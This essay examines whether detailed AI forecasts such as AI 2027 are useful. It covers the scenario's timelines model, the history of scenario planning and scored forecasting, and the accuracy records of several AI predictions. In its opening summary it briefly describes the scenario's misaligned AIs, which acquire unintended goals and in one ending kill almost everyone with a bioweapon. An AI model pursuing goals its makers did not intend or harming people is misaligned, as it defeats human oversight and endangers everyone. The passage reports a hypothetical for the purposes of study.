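# Can the Future of AI Be Anticipated Usefully Without Precise Prediction?

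## What does it mean to anticipate AI's future without predicting it?

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a month-by-month account of how AI could develop between mid-2025 and about 2030, with dates, computing budgets, company revenues and even the goals of AI systems that nobody had built. But Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote in the foreword that they "won't be right about everything" and that much of the work was guesswork.

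The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that represents whichever American AI firm is ahead. In 2025 its AI agents are clumsy and expensive. By early 2026 they make its research on algorithms 50% faster. Early in 2027 China steals the weights of one of its models (the numbers that training produces, which are needed to run a copy). By March OpenBrain has an AI that codes better than its best engineers. Each AI then helps to build a better one, and by December the company has a superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. But training has given the AIs goals that their makers did not intend. An employee leaks the evidence, and a committee of company and government people votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending the company continues, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending the company switches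 to a safer way of building AI, which works.

A story that makes this many claims will almost surely get some of them wrong. If it had twenty independent details, each with a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all twenty were right would be about 12%. *AI 2027* has far more than twenty, and many of them are less than 90% likely. Eli Lifland, a co-author, recalled in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research, that the team put perhaps a 10% or 20% chance on AIs ending up with the particular goals they have in the story. The team called the task impossible and compared it to the American military gaming out a war over Taiwan. Can an account that is almost surely wrong in its details still leave people better placed than they would be without it, and how could anyone tell?

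Lifland defends detail on the grounds that specific statements, though less likely to be true than vague ones, give other people a place to start disagreeing. He also explained why picking the most likely event at every step doesn't produce a realistic story. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, the best guess for each month is that it won't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52%. A story made only of best guesses is therefore too calm, and Lifland thought in hindsight that *AI 2027* probably had too few strange events.

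### Five ways to state a forecast

Readers can easily confuse different kinds of statements about the future, so a single example helps to distinguish them. In *Timelines Forecast*, a technical supplement to the scenario, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when the leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. Under their full definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer.

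| Kind of forecast | What it consists of | The superhuman coder, stated that way |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | A single date or value | It arrives in March 2027. |
| Probability forecast | A chance that an event happens, or a spread of chances over dates | The median date is 2030, with an 80% interval from 2026 to after 2050. |
| Conditional forecast | A forecast of one event given that another does or does not happen | If it arrives in March 2027, the median date for superintelligence is April 2028. |
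| Scenario | A connected account of how events could unfold, with or without a probability | China steals a model early in 2027, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder by March, and by June 250,000 copies of an AI are writing the company's code. |
| Timelines model | A calculation that turns assumptions into dates | AIs can do 15-minute tasks in March 2025, that length doubles every 4.5 months, and the job needs 10-year tasks, so it arrives in about 2031. |

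The story's date of March 2027 looks like a point forecast on its own, but the forecasters' own estimates were later. Once they had allowed for politics, the economy and other outside influences, Lifland's median in April 2025 was 2030 and Nikola Jurkovic's was 2028, while three professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch jointly estimated 2033. In November 2025, the AI Futures Project added a note to its website saying that 2027 had been the authors' most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. Someone can give 2027 a higher chance than any other year and still put more than half of the total probability on 2029 and after, because that probability is spread over many years.

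In *Introducing AI 2027*, published at the launch, co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly the "80th percentile fast" case, which leaves about one chance in five that events move at least that quickly. Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely year and, Alexander admitted, because changing it would have been annoying.

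Companies' forecasts are also hard to judge when they leave out the probability. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* asks how likely the AI company Anthropic thought its own dated prediction was, since some of its wording ("we expect") suggests better than even odds and other wording does not. Without that probability, outsiders would learn little about Anthropic's judgement if the prediction failed in 2027, because failure is a bad sign for a 90% forecast but the most likely result for a 30% one.

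Readers misread a conditional forecast when they ignore its condition. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed a superhuman coder in March 2027 and estimated how long superintelligence would take from there. Their 80% interval for its arrival ran from June 2027 to after 2100. The scenario puts superintelligence in December 2027, four months before their conditional median. The estimates for the superhuman coder are also conditional, because Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no serious break in supply chains, and no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves.

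The timelines model in the table is a stripped-down version of theirs, simple enough to do by hand. It starts from an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had put the best public model's horizon at 15 minutes for 80% success. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 10 years on the same kind of test. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 80,000 times as long, or a little over 16 doublings. At 4.5 months each, these take just over six years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, which Lifland gave a 45% chance, they take about three years and the date moves to 2028. The real model drew each input from a range and allowed for AI speeding up research. Lifland's median from it was 2027 in April 2025,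 and 2029 after he revised the model in May.

### Where scenarios and scored forecasts come from

Scenario planning grew out of a failed attempt to calculate how to fight a nuclear war. After the Second World War, the RAND Corporation, a research centre that the US Air Force had set up, tried to do this with the statistical methods that had worked well for individual engagements. *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) describes the first plan that resulted, which was to send a fleet of ageing turboprop bombers without bombs to swamp the Soviet Union's air defences, because the United States did not have enough fissile material to arm them. Herman Kahn, a mathematician and physicist at RAND, instead wrote scenarios of imaginary nuclear wars, because there was no record of past ones from which to work out odds. He wanted these scenarios to give planners an "ersatz experience",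 meaning artificial case histories to reason from.

Businesses then adopted the method. Pierre Wack, who led scenario work at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in the early 1970s, had his team describe futures in which producing countries held back oil and the price jumped. Shell's managers had therefore considered such a world before the embargo of October 1973. Wack cared less about whether a scenario came true than about whether it changed managers' assumptions. A common later version takes two large uncertainties and describes the four worlds formed by combining their extremes. Planners in this tradition do not assign probabilities to those worlds, because they believe a person can judge a distant future plausible but cannot calculate its odds.

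In a 2005 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, events that political experts called 100% certain happened only 80% of the time. IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence services, ran a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015 to find out whether anyone could do better. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, five teams and a control group put probabilities on hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitical events more than a month and less than a year away. The organisers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and what happened, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives 70% to an event that occurs scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

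Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran the winning team. Scoblic and Tetlock report that its top performers scored 30% better than career CIA analysts who had access to classified information. They also write that forecasters' accuracy fades towards guessing when they look three to five years ahead, and that forecasters need questions exact enough for a clairvoyant to answer without asking what the questioner meant. "Will there be at least two American deaths in a skirmish with the Chinese navy by 31 December?" meets that standard. Policymakers care more about "Will China threaten American interests?", which is too vague to meet it.

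Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. Planners write several scenarios for a distant date. For each one, they devise a cluster of short-range questions whose answers would distinguish it from the others, and good forecasters assign probabilities to those answers. If the probabilities across a cluster move in the same direction, the planners adjust their strategy and then write new scenarios and questions. RAND, for example, had sketched four scenarios for China in 2050, from "triumphant" to "imploding", and one question for the triumphant scenario was whether Chinese growth would exceed 10% in 2023. Scoblic and Tetlock conceded that analysts are poor at recognising which current events will matter. They hoped that a varied set of precise questions would guard against that, but the article reported no trial of the combined method.

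*AI 2027* doesn't fit neatly into either tradition. Planners who follow Kahn write several futures and don't claim that any of them is accurate, whereas the AI Futures Project wrote one main storyline that branches late and named predictive accuracy as its goal. It included numerical forecasts alongside the text, as Tetlock would want, but most of the story covers the period for which his results give the least reason for confidence.

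### What defenders claim for the method

Defenders of detailed AI forecasts make three separate claims for them, and evidence for one does not support the others. One claim is that writing a forecast down exposes its assumptions, so that other people can check them. But this doesn't work if the written assumptions are not the ones that produced the forecast. This is a concern for *AI 2027* because Lifland told AXRP that its timelines and takeoff forecasts came fairly late, that moving the story's dates would have taken a great deal of work, and that the forecasts served mainly to explain the team's reasoning.

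They also say that a public forecast puts disagreement on record. The AI Futures Project encouraged critics to publish their objections, offered prizes for rival scenarios, and hoped that people could then "evaluate years later who was right". That evaluation could fail, even if every assumption is clear, if the two sides cannot agree on what would count as being right.

The AI Futures Project also says that forecasters can revise as evidence comes in, and it has revised its own forecasts. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its earlier model had, and *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) then moved the dates slightly earlier. Revisions help only if they follow the evidence and come early enough for someone to act on them.

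The main rival to the picture in *AI 2027* appeared in the same month. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) treat AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, comparable to electricity, and consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. They argue that inventions take time to have large effects, because engineers have to turn a new method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and firms and laws have to change around it. Faster progress in the laboratory does little to speed up those later stages, so they expect large effects to arrive gradually, over decades. In a later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that when the *AI 2027* team asks them what the world will look like in 2027, they answer "pretty much like the world in 2025". They decline to write scenarios for later decades because they think that human and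 political choices leave very different futures open. They would rather see governments build resilience, the capacity to adapt to unforeseen harms. They also say they do not recognise the cruxes (questions whose answers would change someone's mind about the whole dispute) that Alexander picked out in his reply to them.

### A test of usefulness

A forecast can be partly right and still help no one, so accuracy alone doesn't make it useful. A forecast is useful if it improves a decision or a belief more than an alternative that takes less work would. *AI 2027* took a lot of work. Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, three people eventually worked on it full time, and the team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people.

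Extending a trend line takes an afternoon. With Lifland's 10-year threshold, the straight line above gives 2031. With Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half of work, the same line gives the end of 2028, so even this simple method requires a judgement about where to stop. The rest of the model, chiefly the accelerating doublings and the help that AI gives to research, brought Lifland's median forward to 2027 and then put it at 2029. The model was worth the extra work if those additions are sound, but otherwise a reader would have done better with the line.

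A person who has to make a decision about AI will act on some view of its future, even if they say "I don't know." That answer takes little effort and spares people from preparing at great expense for the wrong year. But an official who must set a security standard for AI companies, and who says that nobody can know what is coming, will probably keep the present standard, which is a good choice only if change is slow. Expert opinion may not be much better than what a person can learn from the news. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock accepted as roughly accurate the remark that the average expert in his studies would have a hard time beating an attentive reader of the *New York Times*.

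The AI Futures Project also claims that working through the whole scenario made its authors notice questions they had missed, a benefit that doesn't depend on predicting dates. In the scenario, for instance, stolen model weights become more valuable once the model can speed up research, so a company's security matters more as its AI improves. A trend line wouldn't show this connection, but a two-page memo could explain it, so a book-length scenario has to do better than a memo on this count.

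## How accurate have detailed AI forecasts been?

If a forecaster makes ten independent claims, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 11%. With twenty claims, the chance falls to about 1%. One wrong detail in a scenario is therefore very weak evidence about its author's skill.

However, claims about AI usually depend on one another. Suppose that AI progress over the next year is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that each of the ten claims has a 95% chance of coming true in a fast year and a 65% chance in a slow one. Each claim still has an 80% chance overall, but the claims now tend to succeed or fail together, so the chance that all ten come true rises to about 31%. It would reach 80% if no claim could come true without all the others. Dependence can also lower the chance. If a company has a fixed supply of chips, training a much larger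 model leaves fewer chips for serving customers, so the chance that it does both is lower than the product of the two chances.

In a story where each event leads to the next, the author may use "80%" to mean the chance of an event given that all the earlier ones have happened. Those chances already account for dependence between events, so multiplying them is correct, and the chance that ten such events all happen is again about 11%.

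Getting ten related claims right is weaker evidence of skill than getting ten unrelated ones right, even though dependence between claims doesn't change the average score. In the example with fast and slow years, the forecaster averages eight right out of ten overall, but 9.5 in a fast year and 6.5 in a slow one, so the result depends heavily on which kind of year it was.

### Kokotajlo's scenario from 2021

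Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The essay describes AI year by year from 2022 to 2026. He wrote it the way he later wrote *AI 2027*, by guessing what would happen in the next year, assuming that guess was right, and then guessing the year after. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that reality had stayed closer to this story than he expected.

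In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), an outside reader picked out 35 predictions about 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. (These totals are sums of the yearly figures, because the post's own total row contains an error.) The share judged fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. Such a decline is normal when each year of a forecast builds on guesses about the year before.

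Whether 54% is a good score depends on how hard the predictions were, so the grader also rated their difficulty, from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). Every prediction that turned out wrong was rated at least 3. One of the most impressive predictions was that the largest training run by 2024 would use about 5×10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A commenter pointed to Grok-2, which xAI trained that year with about 3×10²⁵. For 2025, Kokotajlo predicted that making models bigger would no longer be the exciting thing, and that developers would instead run them for longer before they answered, in "bureaucracies" of cooperating copies. This is a fair description of the reasoning models and AI agents that companies were selling by then. But he wrongly expected developers to get there by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, when they mostly used mathematics, coding and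 web research problems.

Several of his other misses were about politics and industry. He expected AI propaganda to grow until liberals and conservatives used separate versions of the internet, which didn't happen. He expected new factories to end the chip shortage in 2024, but the shortage got worse. He also expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in 2024, but it did so in 2022.

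The grades are rough. The grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after hearing from Kokotajlo's colleague Lifland. Other people might have graded differently. For example, Kokotajlo predicted that 2024 would bring no models substantially bigger than those of 2023. The grader listed this among Kokotajlo's best predictions, but Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger ones.

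The essay's record is also subject to selection bias, because its success is a large part of why people pay attention to its author, Kokotajlo. If a hundred people had written such scenarios in 2021, the best would look impressive in 2026 even if nobody had any special skill. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander summed up the record as "He got it all right" before listing exceptions, but Kokotajlo himself said he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. *AI 2027* is a fairer test because he was already well known when he published it. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measured progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in that scenario.

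### The 2025 AI Digest survey

A survey that fixes its questions in advance avoids some of these problems, because nobody can choose afterwards which predictions to grade. AI Digest, a project co-founded by Lifland that explains AI progress to the public, ran such a survey around the start of 2025, in which 421 people forecast where AI would stand at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

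| Question | Level at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human expert level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (tasks from professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
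| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, though the FrontierMath result was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and reported that it had raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual outcome among people who answered before the announcement, and about 10% above it among those who answered after. These errors partly cancelled when Epoch AI combined the two groups.

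The benchmarks were also less exact than they look in the table. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, in the middle of the forecast period. The RE-Bench outcome covers five of the seven problems and comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, because nobody had run the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters guessed too high, and Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions were the reason. But The Decoder later reported, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, that OpenAI had audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82. Faulty tests may therefore explain part of the shortfall.

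Among the benchmarks, forecasts were least accurate for Cybench. Epoch AI thought there were two likely causes, based on the few dozen explanations that forecasters gave. Some forecasters didn't extrapolate the existing trend because they thought the tasks were hard. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking invites scrutiny.

The forecasters did worst on revenue. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, which is still far too low.

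AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would go from low to medium, 65% that the autonomy rating would too, and 30% that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks would go from medium to high. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts had an average Brier score of about 0.52, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three related questions are too few to reveal much about skill, but Epoch AI found a mistake behind the 30% forecast. Many forecasters focused on whether AI could invent a new weapon, but OpenAI's definition also counted a model that gave useful help to a person with basic training.

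AI Digest recruited the respondents mainly through X and its newsletter. Of the 73% who reported professional or academic experience in AI, four in five had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters put more than a 10% chance on such machines leading to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. One might expect such a group to overestimate progress, so its low forecasts for Cybench and revenue are stronger evidence of a general tendency to guess low than the same forecasts from sceptics would be. The group may have overestimated public concern simply because people who worry about AI overestimate how much others worry.

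Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The second group's benchmark forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference could be due to chance. So a year of benchmark results did little to show which group was right about the longer run. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think that human-level AI is decades away, because they doubt that the benchmarks measure what matters.

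Between 111 and 149 people per question also gave an 80% interval, a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. If forecasters judge their own uncertainty well, about 80% of these ranges will contain the answer. The share that did was between 86% and 87% for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. However, all 111 revenue ranges were compared with the same result, so one surprising year of sales could make many of them miss together.

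Other groups have been more overconfident. Carlini (2025, *AI forecasting retrospective*) asked readers of his website for 90% intervals on 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030. Their ranges for the best AI's rank in a programming contest were so narrow and scattered that at least half were certain to miss, whatever the result. He found the same overconfidence in people who expected AGI soon and those who thought AI was a fad.

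### Superforecasters and expert panels

Most of the AI Digest forecasters had no record of good forecasting, and people with such a record might do better. Some of them took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease, as well as superforecasters, generalists who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. The institute also wanted to see whether the two groups would persuade each other, and they largely failed to.

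The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares AI outcomes with the chances that participants had given them. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers.

| AI outcome | Chance given by superforecasters | Chance given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
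| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than happened, and the superforecasters were further off. This may be because they kept a habit that works in geopolitics, where forecasters do well by assuming that most dramatic events won't happen this year. That caution works badly for a technology that improves quickly.

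Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, however. The median superforecaster expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

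Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend would continue. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. For short-range questions like these, an expert's judgement may therefore add little to extending the current trend.

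The institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks the same people new questions every month. It has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for 2030. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. But the same post notes that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different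 problems, which makes the jump look smaller.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts of AI's time horizon. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was most of the increase the panel had expected over eight months.

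These early results probably make the panel look worse than its final record will. A new model can show at any time that a forecast of the best score by the end of 2026 was too low, but nobody can be sure that a forecast was too high until the year ends. Reports published before the deadline will therefore show more forecasts that were too low than too high, even if forecasters make both mistakes equally often. The tournament's results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are better evidence that experts underestimate AI, because the deadlines for those questions had passed.

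### Forecasts decades ahead

People have predicted the arrival of human-level AI since the 1950s. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) examined 95 such predictions and found that they most often put it 15 to 25 years in the future. The paper found no evidence for the joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths. Someone who predicts AI in 20 years gets almost no feedback in the meantime, so it is hard to become good at making these predictions.

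Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, but this finding rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the data never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person reached their prediction, in which "expert authority" was one possible method. As a result, people such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

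Armstrong also sorted the predictions by type of predictor. Researchers working on AGI put AI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of their predictions, futurists in 47%, other AI researchers in 27%, and everyone else in 13%. Armstrong warned that the data were sparse. The tendency to choose a date about two decades away appeared in every group except "everyone else".

Recent surveys have also drifted towards dates about two decades away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date in surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061, in results published in 2018, to 2047, in a 2023 survey. The review leaves open whether researchers had learned from real progress or had fallen into the old habit of answering "about two decades". The 2047 date was 24 years ahead. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put AGI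 in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100, which is also 24 years ahead. This may be a coincidence, because the two surveys used different people and different definitions. But the median in the 2018 results was more than 40 years ahead, and habit alone would not explain why later estimates were so much closer.

The wording of the question matters even more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) reports the 2023 survey by Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts. They asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the median was 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation too. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks.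 The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view and formed one from the question's wording.

An accurate short-range record doesn't solve this problem. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 short-range questions and the probabilities they gave to catastrophes by 2100, so the most accurate forecasters had no distinctive long-run view that others could adopt.

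### When forecasters grade themselves

Many of the best-known forecasting records come from the forecasters themselves. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of the 69 predictions graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half. The latest ten had the worst record on full hits, with two, and another five were partial hits.

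*AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gives a reason for every grade, so readers can see that the team's grading was sometimes generous. In 2021 the team predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best existing accuracy with a tenth of the parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). It counted this as a hit based on a model that fell slightly short of that accuracy and had about a fifth of the parameters. The team also says that it never edits a prediction after publication. But it acknowledges in a note that its 2023 prediction that a large AI company would acquire a chip maker was broadened in the next edition to "acquires or builds", and it counted that prediction as a hit too. Counting both as misses would lower the strict success rate only from 48% to 45%, so a few generous grades don't change the overall result much.

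A bigger difficulty is that the predictions have no probabilities. A 48% success rate would be excellent for events that each had a 20% chance and poor for events that each had an 80% chance. The team argues that most of its predictions are about unlikely events, but at least four of the correct ones were that something would not happen or would not change much. One of these was that Nvidia would fail to complete its purchase of the chip designer Arm.

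*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) uses a format that makes failed forecasts harder to excuse. For each of five subjects, including video games and mathematics, it names two tasks, giving AI about an 80% chance of doing the easier one by the end of 2026 and about a 20% chance of doing the harder one. If those chances are right, AI should do about four of the five easier tasks and one of the five harder ones, which readers can check by counting.

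A forecast's grade also depends on when it is graded. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* graded predictions that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made in 2024. It judged AI revenue to be well behind his figure of about $100 billion a year, since reports that spring put OpenAI at a little over $25 billion and Anthropic at $19 billion to $20 billion. In August, Reuters reported that Anthropic's revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). The Business Times put OpenAI's above $40 billion (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). Those two figures total more than $105 billion, so a reviewer using them a few months later would have judged that revenue had reached Aschenbrenner's figure.

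Even an honest grader has to leave some predictions out. The scorecard's reviewer pointed out that the most concrete claims are the easiest to grade, so any such record covers numerical predictions better than claims about strategy, which may matter more. In *AI 2027*, for instance, anyone can check a benchmark score, but it is much harder to judge the story's account of how governments and companies would treat each other.

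### Which quantities people forecast well

Forecasters have done best on quantities that already had a steady numerical record and depended mainly on what AI developers would do next. In the State of AI team's own analysis of its forecasts from 2018 to 2024, predictions about companies' products and behaviour scored 75%, counting partial hits as half, and predictions about research scored 63%. Hardware scored 44%, and geopolitics and investment scored 38% each, though geopolitics and investment had only four predictions apiece. The grader of Kokotajlo's 2021 essay also had the impression that his technical claims were more accurate than his claims about society.

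Many of the misses were errors of timing. In 2018 the State of AI team predicted that access to chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. The team graded this a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Such a forecast is useless to an investor who needs to know what will happen this year, but it could still help a government decide whether to build its own chip factories.

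Most groups have underestimated AI's capabilities and revenue. They have tended to overestimate how strongly the public would react and how quickly some physical things, such as chip factories and carbon-capture machines, would be built. Collier suggested to Kokotajlo that people who expect rapid AI progress generally underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed and said that his 2021 essay had, if anything, underestimated how far AI would spread. The essay predicted that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he put the real number in the billions.

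The correction a forecast of AI progress needs depends on who made it and what they assumed, so not every forecast should be raised. *AI 2027* came from people who already expected very fast progress, and it predicted faster progress for 2025 than occurred.

One wrong assumption can spoil a forecast even when the others are nearly right. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, who later came third in the AI Digest survey, estimated when AI developers would be able to afford enough computation to train a human-level system. Alexander reviewed her work and a related model by Tom Davidson, and a LessWrong comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes his review. He found that both had come close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy. But they had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, and he put the true figure at 200%.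 Over five years, training becomes less than four times as efficient at 30% a year, and 243 times as efficient at 200%. Cotra had based her figure mainly on one paper about one image-recognition task. Alexander could find the mistake because she had listed each number separately and given its source.

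## What is gained by writing a forecast's assumptions down?

Alexander's review of Cotra's forecast came more than five years after her report, but the timelines model behind *AI 2027* got a thorough outside check in about two months. Lifland and Jurkovic published the model's inputs and code with the scenario in April 2025. In June, a critic used them to show, in a derivation short enough to follow in full, that one branch of the model reaches an infinite time horizon in less than four years, however little AI can do at the start.

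### From 15-minute tasks to a date

Lifland and Jurkovic built two versions of the model. The simpler one follows the same steps as the earlier calculation from 15-minute tasks to a date. They also added about 4 months for making a superhuman coder fast and cheap enough, and subtracted about one month because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release. They ran the calculation many times to produce a spread of dates.

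The forecast depends heavily on whether the doublings speed up. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last ("superexponential" growth), 45% that they all take the same time (exponential growth), and 10% that each takes 10% longer. Jurkovic gave these three cases 40%, 50% and 10%.

Call the length of the first doubling T0, and call the share by which each later doubling is shorter α. The doublings then take T0, T0(1 − α), T0(1 − α)² and so on. The time for n of them is:

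T0 × [1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + … + (1 − α)^(n−1)] = T0 × [1 − (1 − α)^n] / α

To get the right-hand side, multiply the sum in brackets by 1 − α and subtract the result from the original sum. Every term cancels except the first and the last.

As n grows, (1 − α)^n shrinks towards zero, so the total time can never exceed T0/α. With the forecasters' central values of 4.5 months and 10%, this limit is 45 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into those 45 months because each takes 10% less time than the one before, so the forecast time horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. The limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so an AI that started with a horizon of one second would reach an infinite horizon on the same day.

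Lifland's threshold of 10 work-years is about 16.3 doublings away. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before (α = 10%), these doublings take 45 × (1 − 0.9^16.3), or about 37 months, compared with 73 months if they all take the same time. The table repeats this calculation with one input changed at a time, and leaves out the speed-up from AI research and the smaller adjustments.

| Input changed | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter | Months if all doublings are equal |
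|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | 73 |
| Starting horizon of 15 seconds, 60 times lower | 41 | 100 |
| Target of 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic's estimate) | 29 | 45 |
| Target of 1,200 work-years (the top of Lifland's 80% range) | 41 | 104 |
| First doubling takes 2.5 months | 21 | 41 |
| First doubling takes 9 months | 74 | 147 |

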